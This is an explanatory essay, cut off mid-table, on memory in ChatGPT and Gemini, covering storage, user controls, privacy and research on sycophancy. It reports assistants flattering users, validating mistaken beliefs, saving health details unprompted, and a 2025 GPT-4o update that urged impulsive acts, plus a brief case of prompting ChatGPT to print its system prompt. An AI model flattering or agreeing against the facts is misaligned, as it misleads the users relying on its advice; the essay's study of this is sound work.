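# Memory and personalisation in AI assistants: do they serve users or capture their attention?

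## What do ChatGPT and Gemini remember, and what do their makers say it is for?

An AI assistant with memory carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and Google added a simple form of it to Gemini that November. Before that, each chat started with no information about the user except any standing instructions they had typed into the settings. ChatGPT now builds a profile of the user from past chats, and Gemini can search the user's email and photos before answering, if the user agrees.

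The companies say memory lets their assistants tailor help to each user. Critics worry that an assistant that stores information about its users can flatter them more precisely and become harder to leave, and that the stored information includes things users might prefer to keep private. The underlying disagreement is about whom memory is for. Under *user-centred design*, companies build and tune memory for what users want and would endorse on reflection. Under *engagement capture*, they build or tune it to keep people using the product, whether or not this is good for them.

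Three kinds of evidence bear on this dispute and are easily confused. Evidence about purpose covers what the makers intend and what they measure when they tune the feature. Evidence about control covers what users can see, correct and switch off, and evidence about effects covers what happens to the people who use it. Purpose does not determine effects, since a well-meaning company can still ship a memory feature that makes its model more flattering, and a company that cares mainly about keeping subscribers can keep them by being useful. Launch posts and interviews are evidence of purpose, but they come from the companies themselves, which have the most to gain from a favourable interpretation.

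### How a model that does not change can remember

The language model inside an assistant is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company fixes in training and which chatting does not change. The model produces a reply by continuing a stretch of text, and it relies only on that text and its weights. The text includes the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and whatever else the surrounding software adds. Engineers call the limit on how much text fits the context window, and they measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

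OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the first test of memory, gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later wants a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. For ChatGPT to "remember" the toddler, a program must put a sentence about her into the model's input before the model starts its answer. The system extracts the information from a chat, stores it outside the model, selects it when it seems relevant to a later question, and inserts it into the text the model reads. The company holds whatever the system extracts about the family, and the selection step determines whether jellyfish come up only in birthday cards or also in answers about tax.

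The software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes the earliest version of ChatGPT's memory in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. He got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, which included a new tool called "bio". According to the prompt, the model could save information by sending it to this tool, and the text would then appear in its context in future conversations. Willison called the design "delightfully simple". Each saved memory was a short note that the user could read and delete in the settings.

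Memory is separate from training on users' chats, which both companies also do to some extent, depending on the user's settings. Training changes the model's weights, and so changes the model for everybody, while memory changes only the input the model receives when it responds to a particular user.

### ChatGPT: from a list of notes to dreaming

OpenAI made saved memories available to a small portion of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024. It dates the proper launch to April, and on 5 September it announced that free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts all had the feature. By then ChatGPT also notified users whenever it updated its saved memories.

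OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 post that introduced the current memory system, illustrates the weakness of the earlier one with a trip to Singapore. If a user told ChatGPT to remember that they were travelling to Singapore in July, it added a note to its list and included that note in the input at the start of later chats. But the system needed a cue about as strong as that. If the user only chatted about flights and hotels, ChatGPT might not save a note. OpenAI compares the experience to talking with a person who jotted down a few things and forgot the rest.

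Nothing updated the note after July, either. OpenAI shows the result in a sample chat where a user who is back home asks for takeaway still open tonight. ChatGPT answers as if it were 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore, and recommends McDonald's delivery and some all-night prata shops. Notes could also contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose list contained both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

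The first large change came on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI released chat-history memory, which let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the list of notes. Pro subscribers got it first and Plus subscribers soon after, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to TechRadar's same-day report, *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025). On 3 June, free users got a lighter version that referred only to recent chats.

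OpenAI has since explained that it did this with an early form of *dreaming*, its name for a background process that combines many chats into an updated picture of the user. A process like this produces a memory profile, a condensed description that goes into the model's input before it answers. For a year, dreaming ran alongside saved memories because, according to OpenAI, it was not yet good enough to work alone. The version that OpenAI began rolling out on 4 June 2026 is meant to work without saved memories, although users can still go back to the old list.

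With dreaming, the user doesn't need to give a command to save the Singapore trip. If they mention it in passing, the background process can save it, and also that they like wildlife photography and sleep badly without strong air conditioning. After the trip, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The same request for late takeaway then brings up a burger place and a Greek restaurant near the user's home in California.

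Users can read and correct a digest of all this on a new page called the memory summary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the same page in less friendly terms. ChatGPT can also use information beyond the digest. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, files the user had stored with ChatGPT and, on some plans, connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for personal context when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching every source for every reply. It can also add a remembered detail, such as a diet or a home town, to a web search.

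OpenAI also published scores for the new system against its predecessor. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the figures:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The recall test uses prompts that the model can answer well only with a fact from earlier chats, and gives credit for using that fact correctly. For preferences, OpenAI's example is whether ChatGPT leaves out meat when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas. The time test uses questions whose right answer depends on what has happened since the user last mentioned the subject, like the takeaway order after Singapore. Accuracy over time improved most, by almost 23 points, as one would expect from a system built to fix outdated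 notes. If the scores are pass rates, as they appear to be, the 2026 system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

These tests measure whether memory works, and a model does well on them mostly by using what it remembers. Restraint counts to some extent, since OpenAI treats an instruction like "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference. But a model could get full marks on all three and still tell a user whose finances it remembers perfectly that a bad business plan is brilliant. OpenAI's post describing what "good memory" looks like includes no test of sycophancy (agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant) or dependence (reliance that a user finds hard to reduce or that displaces their own judgement or relationships). The company may well test for these elsewhere.

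### Gemini: from notes to the inbox

Google started in much the same way. In November 2024 it gave paying users a page called Saved Info, where they could view, edit and delete what they had told Gemini about themselves, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini update just dropped with a game-changing memory feature*. Entries were typically instructions. *Gemini Advanced can now recall and use your past chats* (Li, 2025) gives the examples of avoiding meat recipes and writing code in JavaScript. On 13 February 2025, Google also let Gemini recall subscribers' earlier conversations. Citron (2025), writing for Google in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, said users would no longer have to start over or search for an old thread.

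Gemini recalled past chats only when the user asked it to, as 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* noted. In August 2025 Google introduced *personal context*, a setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats without a request, and turned it on by default. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who once discussed a comic book at length and now wants ideas for a birthday party "unique to me". Gemini suggests a party around their favourite character. 9to5Google reported that both free and paying users would get the setting in the first countries. In Canada, at least, subscribers got it first, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced its extension to everyone there the following year.

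Personal context draws on what people have typed to Gemini. The app could already fetch details from other Google products when a user explicitly asked, for instance by tagging Gmail in a question to find a flight. On 14 January 2026, Google launched *Personal Intelligence* as a beta for US subscribers. It allows Gemini to choose what to look up without being told, and to combine what it finds in several places. The feature connects Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, but only if the user turns the connection on.

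According to *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical account of the feature, Gemini 3's context window (its working memory) holds one million tokens, and a person's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude (Venkatachary, 2026). Google therefore uses a technique it calls context packing, which finds the pieces that matter for the question, condenses them, and puts only those into the context window. For example, if a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on a coming trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking and past restaurant reservations to learn what the person likes. It may also draw on photos, earlier chats, search queries and YouTube history before answering.

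ChatGPT's dreaming does much of its work between chats, when it updates a profile of the user, while Gemini's context packing looks up information about the user after a question arrives. The difference is one of degree, since ChatGPT also looks things up and Gemini also learns from past chats, but it affects the kinds of errors that can occur. A stored profile can become outdated, while a lookup can retrieve the wrong information or give too much weight to what it finds. Google warns of over-personalisation, the use of remembered facts where they are irrelevant, wrong or unwelcome.

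Google widened access to Personal Intelligence quickly. In March 2026 it opened the feature to free users in the US in the Gemini app, the Chrome browser and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, according to its post *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026). In April it added paying users in most of the world, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026). In May it announced Personal Intelligence in AI Mode for nearly 200 countries and territories, with no subscription needed.

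Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) also lists Daily Brief among the May announcements. Daily Brief is an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. For subscribers who have connected their apps, it goes through their inbox, calendar and tasks overnight and prepares a morning digest with suggested next steps. Unlike the features described so far, it does this without the user having to ask. The digest can save a busy person half an hour with their inbox, and it also gives them a reason to open Gemini every day.

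### Altman's ideal, and what has shipped

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described memory in grander terms than any of these products justify, and people often quote his remarks without context. On the day chat-history memory came out, he wrote on X that it pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life". He was describing where he hoped the feature would lead.

A month later, Altman took questions at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The transcript, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, shows that his best-known line on the subject was a reply to a fairly technical audience question about whether customising models for particular uses was a stopgap. He said the "platonic ideal state" would be "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". That context would hold the user's whole life, including every conversation, every book and email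 they had read, everything they had looked at, and data from other services. The model's weights would never change. He immediately added, "We can't get there today".

Technically, this is the existing arrangement taken to its limit. The model stays fixed, and information about the person goes into the input. Nobody would need to choose in advance what to keep, because everything would fit. A trillion tokens is a million times the context window that Google reported for Gemini 3 eight months later.

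In the same talk, Altman was asked how young people used ChatGPT. He called their elaborate set-ups of files and prompts "cool and impressive", then said that they "don't really make life decisions" without asking it and that it had the full context on every person in their lives. He said memory had been "a real change there". He did not say whether he thought it was good or bad that they consulted ChatGPT on life decisions. This was an executive's impression and he gave no figures, but it shows that by May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive knew of people using memory for much more than recipes and birthday cards.

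The phrase "infinite, perfect memory" comes from Altman's appearance on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* has him saying that no human, not even the world's best personal assistant, can remember every word you have ever said, but that AI will. He also says that memory at the time was "still very crude, very early". His interviewer, Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, understood that users would choose how much the system keeps. Kantrowitz imagined a ChatGPT that recalls the decisions a person brought to it, looks at how they turned out, and advises on the next one.

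According to The Independent, OpenAI hoped to reach this ideal in 2026. It had not done so by October of that year, when, according to its help page, memory did not retain every detail from every conversation. Companies have made more progress on the other part of the ideal, connecting the assistant to a person's other data. ChatGPT can draw on Gmail for some users, and Google, which already held users' email, photos and search history, has gone further.

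### The companies' case

OpenAI and Google defend these features by arguing that people ask for help with their own affairs, and that an assistant without the details can give only general answers. In OpenAI's strongest example, a diver asks what to buy in order to use TTL, a mode in which the camera sets the strength of the flash, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a long checklist of parts that the diver must match to one another. With memory, it starts from the camera, the housing and the two kinds of flash that the diver has mentioned before. It names a trigger that suits one flash and a different converter that suits the other, and warns that probably no single device will serve both. OpenAI picked the example to show the feature at its best, but the second answer has a practical benefit, since it could keep the diver from buying the wrong part.

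In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Josh Woodward (2026), the vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, describes waiting in line at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size for his minivan. He concedes that any chatbot could have found the size, but Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres because it had found family road trips in his Google Photos. When the shop wanted his licence plate number, Gemini read it from a picture. Woodward writes that Google does not train its models to learn his plate number, only to look it up when he asks. He also explains the purpose of this kind of personalisation by calling it "a top user request". If he is right, that is some evidence of user-centred design, at least in the sense of giving people what they want. It is harder to tell from requests whether users would endorse the feature on reflection.

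OpenAI and Google make the same promise in their announcements. "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes," OpenAI wrote in April 2025, and Google wrote much the same of Gemini that August. A company could sincerely promise this whether it aimed to serve users or to capture their attention. On the user-centred reading, it is what people would hope for from any good assistant, human or otherwise. Kantrowitz, after his hour with Altman, drew the other implication, that a person who has put years of history into ChatGPT would find it very hard to leave.

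## What do assistants record about people, and how much control do users have?

Researchers who want to know what ChatGPT has stored about people have to ask those people for a copy of their data. European data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 regular users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They paid each participant $5 for their conversations and collected the data from July 2025 to January 2026.

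Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, searched the histories of 80 of these people for saved memories. ChatGPT saves memories with its "bio" tool, and each use leaves a record in the log. The researchers found 2,050 notes belonging to 65 people and matched each note to the message that had triggered it.

Only 84 of those messages contained a phrase like "remember" or "add to memory", so ChatGPT wrote about 96% of the notes without a request. The search may have missed some requests, since the phrases the paper lists are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But a larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, also found few requests. It examined 12,112 notes from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan, and found signs of a request in 0.6% of them. Users may still welcome a note they didn't request.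 For example, someone who mentions that they are vegetarian may be glad not to have to repeat it.

Most of the notes were faithful to what people had written. Dash and colleagues put the share "directly grounded" in users' words at 84%, but they counted how many of a note's words also appear somewhere in the user's history, and a false note could score well on that measure. In a more informative test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each note followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some notes were rated low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. Others were guesses by ChatGPT, which turned "Give me bands like Nirvana" into "User likes Nirvana."

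The paper also reports that 52% of the notes contain psychological information. One begins "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". Another records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they have little money and little access to their doctors. The 52% also includes less intimate notes, because the coding scheme counts preferences as "desires", which appear in 73% of the psychological notes. A note about someone's taste in music can therefore count as psychological, as can one about their fear of failure. Emotions appear in about 7% of all notes.

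### Health details

When OpenAI launched memory in February 2024, it said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user asked. The study's best-known privacy figure is that 28% of notes contain personal data. This is little help in judging whether those steps worked, because personal data includes names and occupations, which OpenAI never said it would avoid.

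Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the notes contained what the GDPR calls special-category data, which covers health, religion, political opinions, ethnicity, sexual orientation and a few other things. Health was the most common kind, appearing in roughly 4% of all notes, and 35% of participants had at least one note about it. An Italian user's list included "L'utente ha l'artrite reumatoide" (the user has rheumatoid arthritis).

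The paper doesn't report how many of these notes users had asked ChatGPT to save. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 140 notes, so even if all 84 requested notes were among them, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 without being asked. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o assigned them and agreed with the human checkers only 74% of the time on average. Still, Garimella, who used a different model to label a different sample, also found medical notes, including one that listed six drugs, most with their doses.

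OpenAI had said only that it was trying to keep sensitive information out of memory, and it may have kept out a good deal. Health was the most common topic of conversation in the full sample of 300 people, at about 10%, and Garimella judged that around 65% of notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But some sensitive information clearly still got through. By October 2026 OpenAI was more cautious on its main memory help page, where it said that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a separate OpenAI help page, still said that ChatGPT is trained not to remember health details proactively.

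All of these figures cover only saved memories, not the profile that chat-history memory builds. Dash and colleagues' data also predate the system OpenAI released in June 2026. That system doesn't need a strong cue to save something, so it could well hold more about people's health than the old notes did, but the study can't show whether it does.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, for people who want an answer without leaving a record of themselves. It uses a smaller open-source model, given examples of real notes, to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message, then warns the user about sensitive details and suggests an impersonal wording. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, two of the researchers judged nearly all the new wordings more private and thought the answers stayed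 useful in about nine cases out of ten. The researchers did not check whether ChatGPT stopped saving notes. The approach suits only questions that have a good general answer, which excludes, for example, asking whether two of your medicines interact, because you have to name them.

### What users can see, correct and delete

Many people never open a settings page, so the defaults matter a lot. Google lets Gemini learn from past chats by default, but users must turn on connections to apps such as their inbox. OpenAI also turns on ChatGPT's memory by default, but it leaves the 2026 memory system off for hospitals and other regulated customers. If their staff switch it on, OpenAI tells them not to enter patients' health information.

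OpenAI calls ChatGPT's memory summary a "high-level view" and warns that it can omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The help page doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If the summary doesn't mention a user's diagnosis, ChatGPT may still have access to it. Under some answers, a feature called Sources lists the chats, notes or emails that contributed, but it may not list all of them. Gemini has a similar label, "Your saved info", which sometimes appears by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

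Correcting a detail is easy in both products. A ChatGPT user can type the correction into the summary, and a Gemini user can say "Remember, I prefer window seats". But the assistant may not always follow the correction later. In Google's technical account of Personal Intelligence, Venkatachary gives the example of someone who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

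Deleting is harder, because ChatGPT can hold the same fact in several places. Suppose a user has told ChatGPT about a diagnosis and now wants it gone. Under OpenAI's rules as of October 2026, the available steps have these effects:

| Step in ChatGPT | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the chat | The conversation | Any saved memory made from it |
| Delete the saved memory | The note, though OpenAI may keep a log for up to 30 days | The chat |
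| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Nothing; ChatGPT brings the subject up less | The original source |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT learned from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | What the summary shows | The chats |

To remove the diagnosis completely, the user has to delete both the note and the chat, then check for it in other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. If they only switch memory off and later switch it back on, ChatGPT can relearn the diagnosis from any remaining chat. Few people would guess this, although none of it is hidden.

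Gemini users can delete saved instructions one at a time, and a setting called Keep Activity controls whether their chats stay in their account history. Turning it off disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar and several other services, so users who want it to read their email must also let it keep their chat history. Even with the setting off, Google holds new conversations for up to 72 hours.

Temporary chats are the simplest protection, but the user has to think of using one beforehand. ChatGPT doesn't create memories from them, though it may still use existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one. Gemini keeps temporary chats out of its memory and training data, according to Android Authority's *New Gemini features will give the chatbot a better memory* (2025).

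ChatGPT has a separate setting for training, called "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may train on a personal account's chats and on what ChatGPT remembers from them. In the launch post for Personal Intelligence, Woodward wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library", only on limited information such as prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. According to the technical account, Google also trains on "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to answer a prompt, so training may include a passage from an email if Gemini used it in an answer, but not emails that Gemini never looked up.

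### The sign in the dog picture

The old list of saved memories at least let people check what ChatGPT would be given about them. Simon Willison, a developer who had admired that design in 2024, noticed the difference soon after chat-history memory arrived. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) recalls giving ChatGPT a photo of a dog called Cleo with the request "Dress this dog in a pelican costume". The picture came back with the costume and a large sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign fitted the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

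A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Willison then prompted ChatGPT to print its profile of him, which did place him in Half Moon Bay. The profile also covered his database work, his cocktail experiments, his fondness for pelicans, the average length of his messages and how many of them counted as "bad interaction quality". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) reposted a long extract in *What LLMs Know About Their Users* to show how much information the model and the company hold about a user.

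Willison thought the summary was rather well judged, but he objected to the loss of control. Good results from a language model depend on choosing what goes into its input, and ChatGPT was now adding material that he had not chosen and could not see. The added material also spoiled an experiment in which he was testing whether a model could work out where a photo was taken. He realised that it could get his location from his earlier chats, and had to start again.

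He asked for memory that stayed inside a single project, and OpenAI released this in August 2025, so he can now keep jokes about pelicans separate from his work. The 2026 controls go somewhat further. The Sources feature might have pointed him to the chat that led to the sign, and an unpersonalised temporary chat would have kept his history out of the photo experiment. But Sources helps only after ChatGPT has answered, and a temporary chat helps only if the user foresees the problem. OpenAI's help page describes no way to see everything that memory will add before ChatGPT answers. Some users think the memory summary is worse than the list of saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they had used the old list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. Some users can still switch back.

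### When memory gets in the way

The sign was a harmless case of over-personalisation, and Google expects Gemini to make similar mistakes. Woodward writes that if Gemini finds hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course, it may wrongly infer that they love golf, when they are there because they love their son, who plays. The user can reply "I don't like golf", but only after the error appears.

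Venkatachary lists several more. Asked to plan a trip to Australia, Gemini may build the itinerary around coffee shops because the user likes them, a fault Google calls "tunnel vision". It may infer from a receipt that someone enjoys heavy metal when the tickets were a present for their brother. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. That suggestion could hurt, and more data might not prevent it, since old emails and photos can easily outnumber signs of the separation.

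Google gives no figures for how often these things happen. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *OP-Bench*, using 1,700 test questions built around 20 simulated users. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests. Others might seem related, as when a software engineer asks for fun things to do with a six-year-old nephew. Further questions test for repetitive answers and sycophancy. The researchers combined six language models with four memory systems and compared each pairing with the same model without memory.

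Memory lowered the overall score in every case, by 26.2% to 61.1%. On the plainly unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving out needless personal references when it had no memory. It scored 77.6 with the simplest memory system and 38 with one of the more elaborate ones. Scores seemed to fall because the memory systems fetched something even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models then gave the fetched text more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length.

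These numbers don't show how often people run into the problem. Human reviewers kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate compared with the answer without it, so the test consists of cases where memory tends to do harm. The questions are also synthetic, and Hu and colleagues did not test the memory features that OpenAI and Google ship. Their results on possible fixes may be more useful. Filtering or condensing the memories before the model read them improved scores by up to 20%, but the most effective methods often made the models worse at recalling facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. A company that tunes only for tests of recall and use, like those OpenAI published, could end up with more unwanted personalisation without meaning to. It would gain nothing from this, since adding unwanted coffee shops to an itinerary neither helps users nor gives them a reason to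 come back.

### The case against keeping so much

The privacy argument is most persuasive when it combines three fairly ordinary facts. First, people talk to chatbots candidly. Karnam and colleagues found that users disclosed more kinds of personal data over time, and 45% of the same group said they used ChatGPT for medical advice. Second, the assistant draws conclusions from what people write and keeps those conclusions until somebody deletes them. Garimella points out that anyone who wanted to learn about a person's life quickly would choose the memory file over years of messy chats. Third, details can identify someone when combined. A home city, an employer and job title, and a pregnant wife's first name may be enough to find someone on LinkedIn. Garimella's analysis of 577 users with at least three notes put 83% at medium risk of identification from the notes alone, and 2.3% at high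 risk.

Courts can also override the company's decisions about how long to keep chats. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The same month, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. A lawsuit against Google alleges that it switched smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet from opt-in to opt-out without notice. Techlicious notes that a lawsuit isn't proof of guilt, and that this one concerns those older features, not Gemini's memory.

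Defenders of memory can argue that users get something in return for their data and can stop whenever they like. Most stored notes are mundane, a remembered camera setup can save a diver from buying the wrong part, and both companies let users turn memory off. This seems to me a good argument for users who know what the assistant keeps and have decided the benefit is worth it. It is weaker for the many users who never asked for a note and have never looked at the list, and it doesn't apply to the people they talk about. More than a quarter of the users in Garimella's sample had notes that identified somebody else, such as a child, a colleague or an ex-partner, and those people have no way of knowing that the notes exist.

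## Does memory make assistants flatter their users?

On Friday 25 April 2025, two weeks after releasing chat-history memory, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

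According to the post-mortem, the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have added to the problem when combined. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to make some kinds of reply more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases" but had no evidence "that it broadly increases it".

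The timing alone is weak evidence that memory caused the flattery. Free users didn't get chat-history memory until June, and OpenAI dealt with the problem by restoring the old model while keeping the memory feature. Memory could still have contributed, because the update also changed how the model used it.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. A company that relies too heavily on users' first impressions can evidently release a flattering assistant without wanting one.

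### When agreement is warranted

An assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian and suggests lentils is following her preferences, not flattering her. A study of memory and sycophancy has to separate cases like this from those where the assistant should have disagreed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only what it calls inappropriate agreement. A reply fails if it endorses, or doesn't sufficiently challenge, a claim that calls for correction. For example, a reply that praises code fails only if the code is broken.

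User feedback can reward flattery, though this depends a good deal on the raters and the topic. The researchers examined three collections of human ratings that companies and academics use to train or compare models. In two of them, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by about 9 and 11 percentage points. In the third, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it, but the gap reached 23 points for unsound moral and interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between two answers.

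### "Was I wrong?"

To isolate the effect of memory, researchers ask a model the same question with and without information about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) did this with real conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who used the study's chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student sent it an average of 90 queries, on topics including coursework, recipes, money and stress.

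The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They adapted these from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and used only cases in which the forum had decided that the asker was in the wrong. Each scenario ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the asker had done anything wrong.

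Models often replied this way with no history at all. The researchers then added either a student's raw conversation or a memory profile condensed from it. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with raw conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
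| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. The conversation contains more information about the person, so how much the model knows does not seem to explain the difference. For the two models they checked, the researchers also found no significant link between sycophancy and how well the model had understood a student's personality. Jain and colleagues suggest that the profile had a larger effect because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. If they are right, part of Gemini's 45-point rise comes from that instruction, which a developer could rewrite without deleting any facts about the user.

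Even synthetic chats with no personal details raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with raw conversation may therefore have had nothing to do with the student.

Information about the user did affect how the models explained political topics. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Including the conversation in the input made no significant difference by itself, but when the model had accurately inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point towards that student's views.

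### Keeping the claim and losing the correction

The students' profiles described them in general terms. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the assistant has stored the user's mistaken belief about the question it must later answer. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, built a benchmark called MIST by generating conversations in which a simulated user insists on a misconception and the assistant gently corrects it. For example, one user maintains that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine. The researchers fed these conversations to Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to their assistants, and then asked a model the question the user had been wrong about.

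Their sycophancy rate is the share of a model's correct answers without history that change to the user's error when memory is added. Suppose a model gets eight out of ten questions right without history. With memory, two of those eight answers change to the one the user believed, and one changes to a different wrong answer. The rate is two out of eight, or 25%. The third changed answer doesn't count because the model didn't follow the user, and neither do the two questions it got wrong from the start.

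On moral questions, the rate for GPT-5.2 was 5.7% when the model could read the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% when it got Mem0's notes instead. The rate was 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. The other four models followed the same pattern, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate went from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was far smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

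Some of the moral questions are less clear-cut than the scoring implies. In one, a bully demands everybody's lunch money, and MIST's right answer is for Sam to stand up to him rather than run out of the room. If a user has already said they think it safer to avoid confrontation, telling them to leave is arguably good advice. The dataset behind these questions left out norms that its contributors found controversial, but part of the 41% could still be warranted agreement. The science questions have firmer answers, and the rise there was under three points.

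Bensal and colleagues mostly blame extraction, the step that turns a conversation into notes. In another of their conversations, the user thinks that John should break up with his girlfriend by text, and the assistant argues for doing it in person. Mem0 stored the user's opinion with four reasons in its favour and none of the assistant's argument. The model had chosen the in-person breakup before it saw this note, and then switched to the text. A model that reads only the note misses the assistant's side of the argument, which the full chat includes.

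Results from altered conversations support this explanation. When the assistant challenged the user's mistake instead of endorsing it, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, but when the user conceded the mistake, it fell to 6.9%. Mem0 mostly records what the user says, so it stores the user's retraction but tends to miss a correction from the assistant.

Users' correct beliefs also steered the model. Where GPT-5.2 had been wrong and the user right, with Mem0's notes it switched to the user's view on about 87% of moral questions and 38% of science questions. This looks less like ordinary flattery than a failure to separate what the user believes from what is true, which is harmless when the user is right.

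The researchers then tried three changes to Mem0, and checked each one against a separate test of how well the model recalled facts from long conversations:

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
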